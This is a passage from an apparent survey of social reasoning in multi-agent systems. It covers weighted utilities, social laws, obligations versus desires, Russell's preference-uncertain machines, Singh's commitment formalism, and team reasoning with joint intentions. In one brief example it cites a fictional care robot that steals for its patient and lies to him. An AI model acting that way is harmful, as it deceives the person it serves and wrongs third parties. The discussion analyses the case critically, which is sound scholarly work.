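A weighted sum also has to include the right parties. The firebosses counted one another's losses but not those of any campers in the park, and when time was short they ignored some of one another's losses too. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, makes this choice explicit by using the philosophical idea of a moral community, the set of those whose interests count. The delivery robot's designer would still have to decide whether that community includes the children in the park.

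The agent must then compare one party's gains with another's losses. Ana could rate her walk by the sea 2 or 50, because the zero and the unit of her scale were arbitrary. If the second snow-clearing robot reported its payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0, a weight of 0.1 would have the same effect as a weight of 1 on the original scale. Agents that know this have a reason to exaggerate their payoffs. Hogg and Jennings could assume comparable utilities because every fireboss measured success in land.

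They also acknowledge that maximising a sum can be unfair. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) considers robots that must choose one meal for a family with different tastes. Suppose three people rate curry at 10, 9 and 0, and pasta at 6, 6 and 5. Curry has the higher total, 19 against 17, but one person will hate it. A robot that tries to make the worst-off person as well off as possible will serve pasta.

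An agent can limit exploitation by giving weight only to the interests of those who return favours. Sandip Sen (2002) reports in *Believing others* that such reciprocity improves individual and group performance in the long run, though selfish agents can still exploit it in the short run. But this rule would again leave out the children in the park, who can't return a favour.

Another safeguard is to limit how much an agent will sacrifice. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, simulate cars that find a mattress on the road. By default, removing it delays a car by 10 time steps and driving round it by 5, so removal saves the group time if at least two more cars would otherwise have to drive round it. Their benevolent car removes the mattress only if it can still arrive on time. They present this car as an answer to Castelfranchi, who thought universally benevolent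 agents were neither autonomous nor rational. The car chooses to help and still reaches its goal, but it will never miss its deadline to help others, however great their need.

### Rules that remove options

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), proposed settling conflicts before the agents start work. A social law forbids some of the agents' possible actions. It should forbid enough to prevent them from interfering with one another, but still let each achieve its goals. For example, robots on a grid can avoid collisions without negotiating if the law fixes which way they may drive along each row. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a suitable law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

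If a law removes the option of leaving the snow, both robots clear it and get 3 each, even if neither cares about the other. But if the robots can break the law, each gains 2 by doing so while the other obeys, so the firms need an expected penalty above 2. A law that everyone must drive on the right needs no such penalty, because nobody gains by being the only one on the left.

An agent that obeys a law because the forbidden action is missing from its program also can't make exceptions. If the law keeps delivery robots out of the park at lunchtime, a robot carrying urgent medicine will take the road even if the school would let it through. To consider breaking the law, the robot must represent it as a reason that can conflict with other reasons.

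### Obligations beside desires

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues added norms and obligations to the BDI model. In *The BOID Architecture* (2001), Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues made obligations a separate component, alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component contains conditional rules. The agent starts with what it observes and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds and whose result doesn't contradict anything it has already derived. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse.

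Suppose it is lunchtime, the delivery robot has an urgent parcel, and its rules are:

- **Belief:** if I keep out of the park, the parcel will be late.
- **Obligation:** if it is lunchtime, keep out of the park.
- **Obligation:** if I go through the park, drive at walking pace.
- **Desire:** if a parcel is urgent, go through the park.

| | Social robot | Selfish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that wins | Keep out of the park | Go through the park |
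| Rule that loses | Go through the park | Keep out of the park |
| Rule that then applies | The parcel will be late | Drive at walking pace |
| What the robot does | Takes the road | Drives slowly through the park |

The selfish robot still obeys the speed rule, because none of its desires conflict with the rule. Even a robot that ranks obligations above desires will go through the park if it already intends to and ranks intentions above obligations.

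Weights allow trade-offs that a strict ranking of components does not. Under a strict ranking, the social robot will take the road even if the parcel contains urgent medicine, and the selfish one will break the lunchtime rule to save a second. Broersen and colleagues also allow a designer to rank individual rules, so a rule about medicine could come above the lunchtime rule. However, the designer has to anticipate the exception. *Modelling Social Attitudes of Agents* (2007) considers agents under rules that nobody enforces, and one of its models includes both commitment to the law and personal interest.

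A social agent in this sense may also behave badly. Suppose the firm forbids its robots to deliver to a poor district. The social robot will obey, while a selfish one that wants the delivery fee might serve the district. The architecture resolves conflicts between obligations and desires, but it doesn't test whether an obligation should be in the program. A designer could reject rules that do more harm than good to those they affect, but measuring that harm would bring back the problems of the weighted sum.

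### Preferences or norms for machines that serve people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) explains that he wants to replace the "standard model", in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. Like King Midas, designers may specify something they don't really want. A machine that is uncertain about people's objectives has a reason to ask for guidance and to let people switch it off.

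Suppose a delivery robot is considering leaving a parcel with a neighbour. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance the customer would welcome this (worth 10) and a 0.4 chance the customer would hate it (worth −10). Leaving the parcel has an expected value of 2, and taking it back to the depot is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the customer answers correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that was already certain would gain nothing by asking. If the customer gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should ask only if e is below 0.4.

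Russell's machine has no interests of its own to put first. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* similarly proposes that agents take account of people's desires, goals and preferences while still learning what they are. But concern for others doesn't by itself keep an agent honest. *Why and How Should Robots*, a set of slides, quotes a fictional care robot that takes something for its patient, Frank, and lies to him for the sake of his health. A robot could steal and lie while maximising a utility that consisted only of Frank's welfare.

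Russell could reply that his machine should consider everyone's preferences, including those of the shopkeeper it steals from. But if Frank gains 5 and the shopkeeper loses 1, the theft still increases the unweighted sum.

Wright and Sparks object that people may want things that aren't good, a point they say Russell recognises. They want machines to respond to reasons for having some ends and not others. This would answer Hitchcock's complaint about the indifferent parent, but a machine that judged people's ends might also overrule those people when its judgement was wrong. Wright and Sparks reply that responding to reasons would include being uncertain about ends in the right way. They leave the account of that uncertainty to a fuller paper.

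Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences. They argue that preferences don't capture the full content of human values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They think an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A care robot would then refrain from stealing, however much the patient would gain, because theft violates the standards of a carer's role.

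Joel Leibo and colleagues argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that people often act by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this. Members of a community maintain the answers by approving or disapproving of one another's conduct. What is appropriate depends on the setting, so a joke that suits a comedy club may be out of place at a funeral. On this account, a machine can behave appropriately without first finding one set of values that everyone shares.

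A defender of preferences can reply that people have preferences about norms too. If most customers dislike being served by a thief, a robot that learns their preferences will have a further reason not to steal. But the shopkeeper's protection then depends on what others happen to want, like the promise that was only an entry in U. The defender has a stronger point about bad norms, because people who want to reform a rule often begin with whom it harms, and for that they need some account of interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can partly accommodate this, since on their view those whom a standard harms should have a say in negotiating it. Leibo and colleagues' account offers less protection, since a community may approve of cruelty. Existing norms may also give little guidance on what a new kind of machine should do.

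A designer can combine the two approaches. Nashed and colleagues build on planners that solve decision problems subject to ethical constraints. The delivery robot could first rule out the park at lunchtime, then choose the remaining route with the best weighted total for its customer, its firm and the people it passes. The first step would apply Hitchcock's requirement that a means be permissible. But a general rule against using the park at lunchtime doesn't specify whom the robot would wrong by breaking it, or who could give the robot permission.

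## Commitments that one agent owes to another

A social commitment is an obligation that one agent (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor). If the delivery robot has promised the school to keep out of the park at lunchtime, the robot owes this to the school, and the school can release it from the promise.

### From adopting a goal to owing an action

In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), Castelfranchi builds social commitment and contract out of two simpler relations between agents, goal delegation and goal adoption. An agent delegates a goal when it counts on another agent's action as part of its own plan, and adopts a goal when it takes the goal on because another agent has it.

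Suppose a baker wants a cake delivered to Ana. A delivery robot learns of this and decides to bring the cake on its next trip, so it has adopted the baker's goal. The baker sees the robot coming and stops looking for a courier, so he has delegated the delivery to it. The robot still owes him nothing. If it changes its mind, he will be disappointed, but he can't accuse it of breaking a promise.

Once the robot tells the baker that it will deliver the cake and he agrees, he can check whether it has set out, demand that it deliver, and complain if it doesn't. Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, reports that Castelfranchi sets several conditions for such a commitment. The creditor, here the baker, must want the result, both agents must know that he does, and he must accept the commitment. The debtor, here the robot, must also be committed to not opposing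 his complaints if it backs out. Singh drops most of these conditions, but he too pairs the commitment with a right. On his definition, the baker has a claim against the robot exactly when the robot has a commitment to the baker.

### Why beliefs and intentions are not enough

Castelfranchi and Singh agree that a social commitment can't in general be reduced to the agents' mental states. It differs from an agent's internal commitment to its own intention, and either can exist without the other.

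Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a real commitment to every passenger but no matching intention, because it can't have the goal of getting all 120 on board. It expects some passengers not to turn up, and if more than 100 turn up, it compensates those it leaves behind.

Earlier researchers had tried to build commitments out of mutual beliefs, where each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects with the case of Bianca, who offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop her from buying one elsewhere. Alessia suspects this, so they have no mutual belief that Bianca will supply the camera. Alessia can still complain if she tries to buy it and Bianca refuses. Mutual belief is also fragile, because a doubt at the hundredth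 level would destroy it, but such a doubt would hardly release Bianca from her commitment. Agents also generally can't create mutual belief by exchanging messages that may arrive at any time.

These cases are convincing evidence that a commitment cannot be reduced to the mental states of the debtor and creditor, but they leave open whether it depends on the attitudes of a wider community. Singh himself says that an offer binds because of a convention, and that a convention prevails only where people commit to it and to acting on it. It is not obvious what made those commitments binding.

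Castelfranchi (1997) maintains that the individual's social action and mind are the real foundation of all sociality, and Singh says that Castelfranchi ties commitments to patterns of belief, goal and intention much more strongly than Singh's own account does. In *Social and individual commitment*, Cavedon, Rao and Tidhar (1997) formalised parts of Castelfranchi's concept within the BDI framework. Singh's version has a practical advantage for agents built by strangers, because a broken commitment can be recognised without knowing the agent's mental state. If a friend promises you a lift to the airport and doesn't come, you can tell that he broke the commitment before you know whether he forgot, had an emergency or never meant to come.

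### A delivery contract from offer to breach

The form that Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013) use in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. The robot's offer to the baker might be

C(robot, baker, the baker pays 20 by noon, the cake reaches Ana by 15:00)

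Singh adds a context, the organisation in which the two agents deal with each other, such as an online marketplace. A commitment can then go through these changes:

| Change | Who makes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The commitment begins |
| Detach | Whoever makes the condition true | The debtor now owes the result |
| Discharge | Whoever brings about the result | The commitment is satisfied |
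| Cancel | The debtor | The commitment ends, and this is a breach if the condition was already true |
| Release | The creditor or the context | The commitment ends without a breach |
| Delegate | The old debtor, or in the 1999 version the new debtor or the context | Another agent becomes the debtor |
| Assign | The creditor or the context | Another agent becomes the creditor |

The baker's contract could use most of them in one day:

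| Time | What happens | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The robot makes the offer | Created, and still conditional |
| 11:00 | The baker pays | Detached, so the robot owes the delivery |
| 12:00 | The robot breaks a wheel, and a second robot takes over its commitment | Delegated to the second robot |
| 13:00 | The baker closes early and transfers his claim to Ana | Assigned to Ana |
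| 14:00 | The second robot drops the delivery for a better-paid job | Cancelled after detachment, and therefore violated |

If the baker had not paid by noon, the commitment would have expired. The robot could also have trusted him and delivered the cake at 10:00, because the result may come before the condition is met.

Ana could not have released either robot from its commitment before 13:00, although the cake was for her. Singh distinguishes the creditor of a commitment from whoever benefits from it. In his example, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. A constable's commitment to a district attorney to serve a citizen with a subpoena has the same form, though the citizen would not usually consider it a benefit.

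The context determines what follows from the breach. Singh compares two merchants who cancel an order. One refunds the customer because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, and the other cancels because the price has gone up. A marketplace might excuse the first and expel the second.

Singh insists that a debtor can cancel at will, whereas Castelfranchi thinks leaving a commitment should be harder. In Singh's scheme, cancelling at will differs from the freedom an agent has over its own intentions, because the second robot can stop driving towards Ana's house but can't make the debt disappear. Singh wants designers to regulate agents by attaching consequences to what they do, rather than relying on making breaches impossible. A designer who controls a whole fleet could remove the option of cancelling, much as a social law removes forbidden actions, but nobody can do that to robots that belong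 to someone else.

### Whether the creditor has to accept

Castelfranchi requires that the agent receiving a commitment accept it, partly because a threat to harm someone would otherwise count as a commitment to the victim. Singh answers that refusing the commitment makes the victim no safer, since the other agent can do the harm anyway. The victim can ignore the commitment or release the other agent from it.

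Singh's rules give a strange result for threats. If a gangster tells a shopkeeper that he will break her window unless she pays, the rules make her the creditor, with a right to demand that he break it. Castelfranchi's condition avoids this.

Singh has the better of the argument about offers. When he posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship, he is committed at once, though she may not reply for days. If the commitment began only when she accepted, a theory would need some other name for what binds him in the meantime. Where acceptance matters, it can go into the condition. Alessia can offer to send Bob some goods if he first commits to paying for them on receipt:

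C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods)

Alessia then owes Bob the goods once he has committed, before he has paid anything.

People also feel bound when nobody has offered or accepted anything. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, describes two colleagues, Polly and Pam, who have never agreed to smoke together but always do so on a balcony during their afternoon break. One day Polly doesn't come. Michael's group asked people how annoyed they would be in Pam's place and whether Polly should apologise. The answers depended on how long the habit had lasted and how much effort Pam had put in. Singh's 1999 theory includes implicit commitments, which agents acquire by belonging to a group, but a commitment in his scheme either exists or doesn't. A robot that relied on this scheme might not notice that a customer had gradually come to count on its daily visit.

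### What a message commits its sender to

Designers of agents need to define what the agents' messages mean. Many have defined meaning in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions, so that an agent properly informs another of something only if it believes it. Singh raises two objections to this in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. The first is that communication is public and beliefs are private, so agents can communicate even if they lack the right beliefs. In an auction, for example, raising your hand counts as a bid whether or not you meant to make one. The second is that nobody can check whether an agent follows a rule about beliefs without knowing how the agent is built, and perhaps not even then.

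He defines messages instead by the commitments they create. Every message carries three claims, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: that it is true, that the sender is sincere, and that the sender is justified in sending it. The most important commitment differs with the type of message:

| Message | Example from the hospital corridor | What the sender answers for |
|---|---|---|
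| Inform | The floor is dry | The floor is in fact dry |
| Promise | I will carry your samples | The samples will get carried |
| Request | Please wait at your end | The receiver has a commitment to accept such requests |
| Permit | You may cross first | The sender has the authority to free the receiver from any commitment not to |

The rival meal robot falsely claimed that its tray wasn't standard, and the deliberation protocol could not catch a consistent liar. Under Singh's definition, the sample robot is entitled to check the tray. If the tray is standard, the meal robot has violated a commitment, and nobody has to find out whether it lied or made a mistake. This doesn't help with claims that can't be inspected, such as the claim that the meals were too urgent to wait. Singh admits that agents in an open system can't safely determine whether another is sincere, so that claim might well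 go unchallenged.

The definition also closes a gap in the deliberation protocol, which let the meal robot retract its acceptance and so remove the entry from its record. If its acceptance was a promise, retracting it is a breach, which an observer who keeps a list of commitments can detect from the messages and the robots' behaviour. The argument about private beliefs applies at least as strongly to language-model agents, since outsiders can often read what they write but have no agreed way to determine what they believe.

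### Commitments among an agent's goals and plans

A debtor can have a commitment without having the matching goal. Singh expects a cooperative debtor to adopt that goal, but the airline example shows that a debtor may not. An agent therefore needs some way to reason about both commitments and goals.

Meneguzzi and colleagues represent goals and commitments as things that change state. A goal can be active, suspended, satisfied, failed or dropped, and a commitment can be detached or violated. A planning program then breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions that the agents can perform. In their example, a customer commits to paying a merchant $100 if the merchant provides some goods. The merchant wants to be paid, so it sends the goods, which detaches the commitment. The program can then plan either one payment or two instalments to satisfy the commitment. If the merchant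 won't send the goods before receiving any money, the two can change the commitments so that the customer pays a deposit first.

In *Social Computing in JaCaMo*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Capuzzimati similarly make commitments available to agents as explicit resources, so that an agent can reason about its social relationships along with its goals and beliefs.

In the purchase example, the customer commits to paying in order to give the merchant a reason to send the goods. Pollock's agent could plan this too. Once the goods had arrived, however, it would delete the payment from its master plan to save $100, unless the consequences were worse than losing the money. The planning program of Meneguzzi and colleagues also allows a debtor to cancel any active commitment, including a detached one, and only records the violation. Their formalism shows whether agents *can* keep their commitments, which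 is useful to know before signing a contract, but the agents still need a reason to keep them.

### Penalties in the snow game

In the snow game, whose payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a penalty above 2 removes the gain from defecting against a cooperator, as it did for social laws. With commitments, the penalty's effect also depends on what the robots have promised.

Suppose the penalty for a breach is 3. The first robot might commit itself to clearing the snow whatever happens, or only if the second robot clears it too. Its payoffs are:

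| First robot | Second robot clears | Second robot leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Clears | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves it, after an unconditional commitment | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Leaves it, after a commitment conditional on the second robot's clearing | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

After the unconditional commitment, clearing is better for the first robot whether or not the second robot clears. After the conditional one, it is better only if the second robot clears. If both robots make the conditional commitment and then leave the snow, neither condition is met, so neither robot has broken its commitment and each gets 1.

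The unconditional commitment has the opposite defect, because the first robot would be bound even if the second refused to promise anything. Alessia's arrangement with Bob solves both problems. The first robot can commit itself to clearing the snow if the second *commits* itself to clearing it:

C(first, second, C(second, first, true, second clears), first clears)

Here "true" means that the second robot's commitment has no further condition. If the second robot accepts, both are bound whatever the other then does. With a penalty of 3, both will clear. If it refuses, neither is bound. Two selfish robots would agree to this, since each expects a payoff of 3 with the arrangement and 1 without it.

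The context has to detect breaches and collect the penalty. If it catches only half the breaches, the penalty must be above 4. If the penalty is certain but only 1.5, a selfish robot will leave the snow, pay the penalty, and still be 0.5 better off than if it had kept its word. The airline treats its passengers in much the same way.

### When no penalty follows

Suppose the delivery robot promises Ana that it will delete a photograph of her hallway. Keeping the photograph would make later deliveries slightly easier, a benefit worth 0.1 to the robot. Nobody would ever find out, so the robot would face no penalty or damage to its reputation.

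On one view, the robot then has no reason to delete the photograph. Michael traces this view to the economists Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank. In their sense, an agent makes a commitment by changing its own future payoffs so that someone else will believe what it says. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his hostage but fears that the hostage will testify. The hostage's promise to keep quiet is worthless, and no court would enforce a contract to that effect. But if the hostage confesses to some other crime and gives the kidnapper the evidence, the hostage will have a motive to keep quiet. A public promise can have a similar but weaker effect, since breaking it makes it harder to find partners later. The promise about the photograph changes no payoffs, so on this view it is not a commitment.

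The philosopher John Searle takes the opposite view. In his early work, as Michael explains, to promise is to undertake an obligation, and even a plain "yes" can count as a promise if the context makes that obvious. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle argues that a promise gives the speaker a reason to act that doesn't depend on what the speaker wants when the time comes. He imagines a man who orders a beer, drinks it, and then tells the waiter that he has examined his motives and found no reason to pay. The man doesn't understand that he freely created a reason to pay when he ordered. For Searle, recognising that reason can produce the desire to pay, so the desire need not come first.

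A follower of Hume can reply that recognising an obligation moves only those who already care about keeping their word. Michael similarly objects that the obligation view doesn't explain why people sometimes feel motivated to keep a commitment and sometimes don't. Searle can accept that some people feel no motivation, since a person can have a reason and ignore it. A harder objection for him is that an obligation might exist only within a practice, like a rule of chess. A robot could agree that its marketplace will list the commitment as violated and still ask why it should care. Singh's formalism doesn't settle this, and he even says that obligations have a moral connotation which commitments lack.

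The payoff view also has a problem, because the penalty can't be what makes something a breach. The marketplace penalises the merchant who cancelled for a higher price because he broke a commitment. The merchant with the ruined factory also failed to deliver, but pays nothing. Similarly, if Ana learned about the photograph, she would have a complaint even if she had no way to penalise the robot. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert considers such a complaint more than a show of emotion. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 161*, she distinguishes shouting at a stranger to stop, which may be morally justified, from demanding something that the other person owes you. She derives the right to make such a demand from joint commitment, which she explains in *Joint Commitment* (2015).

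So one agent can owe another an action without facing a penalty for failing to do it. Searle and the followers of Hume disagree about whether owing the action is enough to give the agent a reason to do it, and Ana's complaint doesn't settle the disagreement. The designer of a robot has to choose anyway. If the designer gave the robot a dislike of breaking promises worth more than 0.1 in its utilities, the robot would delete the photograph. But Ana's claim would then depend on the size of that number, as the school's did.

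The designer could instead use Hitchcock's requirement that a means be permissible, and treat any plan that would violate a detached commitment as impermissible. The robot would then delete the photograph without comparing payoffs, unlike Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which keeps its agreements because that disposition benefits it. This rule works like the filter in IRMA, which blocks options that conflict with the agent's plans, except that the creditor can lift the block. The rule also needs exceptions. A robot with urgent medicine should probably drive past the school at lunchtime if it can't reach anyone to ask. The circumstances would excuse the broken commitment, but the robot would still owe the school an explanation.

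Such a robot is also easier to exploit. In the snow game with no penalty, after it and a selfish partner exchanged commitments, it would clear the path while the partner drove past, and it would get 0. With partners it doesn't trust, it should make its commitment conditional on what they do and, where possible, let them act first.

### Commitments to work against others

Singh describes his notion of commitment as neutral, and its four-part form can be used for any result. The two firms that gain by keeping prices high together can therefore use the same nested commitment as their robots in the snow, and a penalty above 2 will make them keep it. Their customers pay the higher prices but are neither debtors nor creditors, so they can't release the firms and have no claim under the agreement.

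The context offers some protection because, in Singh's 1999 version, it can release a debtor. A marketplace that discovered the agreement could free both firms from it and refuse to collect the penalty. Each firm would then gain 2 by undercutting the other. This protection fails if the firms keep the agreement secret or set up a private group to enforce it.

It also fails if the firms' agents keep their word without any penalty. The reliability that lets Ana trust a robot with a photograph would also let a cartel trust it to keep to an agreed price. The designer therefore has to test whether a commitment is permissible both when the agent makes it and when the agent keeps it, and the test has to take account of people who are not parties to the agreement. The children in the park, like the customers, are not parties. The robot's commitment protects them at lunchtime because the school obtained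 a promise, and the school could release the robot from that promise tomorrow without asking them.

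## Reasoning as a member of a group

A group can fail even when all its members are unselfish and keep their word. Suppose two delivery robots from the same firm have to meet at noon to exchange parcels and can't contact each other beforehand. They can meet at a covered depot (High) or an exposed bus stop (Low). Both robots pursue only the firm's interests, so their payoffs are identical.

| | Second robot chooses High | Second robot chooses Low |
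|---|---|---|
| **First robot chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First robot chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the High-Low game. Both robots should obviously choose High, but it is hard to explain why if each only looks for its best reply to the other. If the first robot thinks the second will choose High with probability p, High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so it should choose High if p is above 1/3. To estimate p, it has to predict a robot that is trying to predict it. Each robot's best reply is to choose whichever option it expects the other to choose, so both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, and best-reply reasoning doesn't favour the better one.

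Caring about the other robot doesn't help a robot choose between High and Low, because adding the other's payoff to its own only doubles every number in the table. A social law could require High, but whoever wrote the law would have to work out that High is best for the pair, and the robots could work that out themselves.

An individualist can reply that a robot with no idea what the other will do should treat both choices as equally likely. High is then worth 1 and Low 0.5, so both robots choose High. This argument treats the other robot as if it picked at random, although the first robot knows that the other is reasoning too. It also fails once the robots have seen each other's past choices. If a faulty map has sent both of them to the bus stop every day for a month, each has good evidence that the other will go there again, so its best response is to go there too, even after the firm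 has corrected the map.

### Asking what we should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people often solve such problems by team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and answers in three steps:

1. It compares the possible combinations of choices and finds the one that is best for the group.
2. It identifies its own part in that combination.
3. It does its part.

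Two team reasoners would both go to the depot, even after the month at the bus stop. Each still needs some reason to believe the other is reasoning in the same way. Sugden thinks members should do their part only if they have this assurance. Bacharach instead lets a team reasoner allow for the chance that other members won't reason as a team.

Bacharach's version also applies to the snow game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each robot reasons as a team member with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the snow. A team reasoner considers what would happen if every team reasoner cleared the snow.

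| Robots that reason as a team | Probability | Average payoff per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 3 |
| One | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 1 |

The overall average is 2.25. If team reasoners also left the snow, the average would be 1, so they should clear the snow. If the probability is t instead of 0.5, the average is 1 + 3t − t², which is above 1 whenever t is above zero. A team reasoner will therefore clear the snow even if its partner almost certainly won't.

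Clearing the snow is good for the pair but often bad for the team reasoner. If the chance t that its partner is also a team reasoner is 0.5, a robot that clears the snow gets 1.5 on average, while one that leaves it gets 3. The group average includes the 5 that a defector gets when its partner clears the snow. If a team reasoner counts only the payoffs of robots that reason as it does, clearing is worth 3t and leaving the snow is worth 1, so it should clear only if t is above 1/3. A designer who controls both robots can avoid the problem by setting t to 1.

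An individualist's reasons to accept team reasoning differ between the two games. In the High-Low game, a robot serves its own aim better by asking what the pair should do. In the snow game, a selfish robot always gains by leaving the snow uncleared. Asking what the pair should do instead doesn't refute that calculation, and a selfish robot may see no reason to ask it. Bacharach thought that people come to identify with a group through how they see their situation, and that shared interests can prompt this, so he did not claim that rationality alone requires them to identify with it.

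A team reasoner still needs the concept "I" to identify its own part. Roelofs's *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* argues that sufficiently connected agents could manage with "we" alone. Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who think of their two bodies much as other people think of their limbs, and suggests that the idea is relevant to artificial intelligences with more fluid boundaries than ours. Two robots that have to find each other at noon are much less closely connected than Alfie and Bettie.

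### What holds a convoy together

Members of a group can manage a brief meeting by each choosing the right part, but in a longer task they also have to keep track of one another. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and rules without acting together. In the convoy, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home.

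Suppose each driver intends to do his part in the convoy as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he may give up the intention as hopeless and speed away. If B recognises the road, he may consider the goal achieved and stop to enjoy the scenery. Even the possibility of these events can break up the convoy. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may think that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

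Cohen and Levesque's individual agent kept a persistent goal until it believed that the goal was achieved or impossible. The obvious extension is for a pair to keep its goal until both members mutually believe one of these things. But a rational driver can't go on pursuing a goal that he privately believes is impossible, so the shared goal would disappear before the mutual belief that was supposed to end it. Levesque and colleagues therefore say that two agents have a joint persistent goal if:

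1. They mutually believe that they have not achieved the goal yet.
2. They mutually believe that both want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, they mutually believe that each has it as a "weak goal".

An agent has a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve the goal, or if it has privately concluded that the goal is met or hopeless and is trying to make this mutually known. So when B recognises the road, he no longer needs to follow A, but he must let A know. A can rely on this and keep leading until B signals. Levesque and colleagues use the same duty to explain why contracts usually require something concrete, since a contractor must be able to show the client that the work is complete.

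They assume in their proofs that the partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. This is a strong assumption, given Singh's objection that messages which may arrive at any time generally can't create mutual belief. B's signal might get lost, and so might A's acknowledgement. Levesque and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by making the goal irrelevant after an expiry date. If both drivers know that the convoy ends at six o'clock, they can tell from their watches when they are free, without exchanging messages.

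### Testing the duty to tell

In *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, Jennings and Mamdani (1999) tested this duty with three agents that diagnosed faults in an electricity network. One agent analysed alarms, another worked out which area had lost power, and the third identified the faulty equipment. If the alarm agent discovered that a disturbance was temporary, the other two would be looking for a fault that no longer existed.

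Jennings and Mamdani extended the duty to cover the team's plan as well as its goal. For example, if the blackout agent misses its deadline because of another task, it should tell the others why and propose a remedy. The team can then reschedule without giving up the diagnosis. They compared three kinds of team:

- In a responsible team, an agent that finds the joint work has become untenable tells the others.
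- In a selfish team, such an agent stops working and saves itself the trouble of telling anyone.
- In an implicit group, agents never agree to work together, but they pass on information that they expect to interest one another.

The researchers varied the chance that the joint work would become untenable. They measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles an agent kept working after this happened, averaged over the three agents and 100 runs. The responsible teams wasted significantly less effort than the others, and the implicit groups wasted less than the selfish teams.

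This measure doesn't include the effort of sending a warning, which was the selfish agents' reason for keeping quiet. Suppose a warning takes 5 cycles to prepare. If it saves two partners 20 cycles each, it is worthwhile. If they would have noticed the problem within 2 cycles anyway, it takes more cycles than it saves.

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe took this drawback into account. His agents flew simulated military helicopters and at first coordinated through rules for particular situations. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, these rules kept failing in unexpected ways. One scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off a fight and flew home without its company.

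Tambe replaced the special rules with STEAM, a general model of teamwork based mainly on joint intentions. A STEAM agent represents what the whole team is doing and which roles this requires. For example, waiting for a scouting report requires a scout, so if the only scout crashes, the company can infer that the activity has failed. It can then assign the role to another pilot or go home. In test runs, STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures.

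The agents also decide which facts are worth reporting. In simplified form, a pilot should report a fact if

chance that the others don't know it × cost of their not knowing > cost of the message

If the penalty for the others' ignorance is 20 and the penalty for sending a message is 2, the pilot should send the message when the chance that the others don't know is above 0.1. Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six conditions, which differed in factors such as visibility and the penalty for communicating.

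| Team | When it communicates | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | When the expected benefit exceeds the cost | Varied with the conditions | Completed the mission in all six conditions |
| Cautious | Always | 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team | Completed the mission in all six conditions |
| Reckless | Only when silence could be very costly | Fewer than the balanced team | Failed the basic mission |

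With more than six pilots, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time. In another exercise, with transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when the transports arrived late.

These comparisons support the rule for choosing messages, but they don't test joint intentions against another theory of teamwork, because all three teams were versions of STEAM. The evidence for the underlying model is that it fixed the earlier failures, although Tambe knew about those when he designed it, and that it worked in other domains. He reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for the transport helicopters without writing new ones, but only 110 for simulated football, where the agents often couldn't recognise what their teammates were doing.

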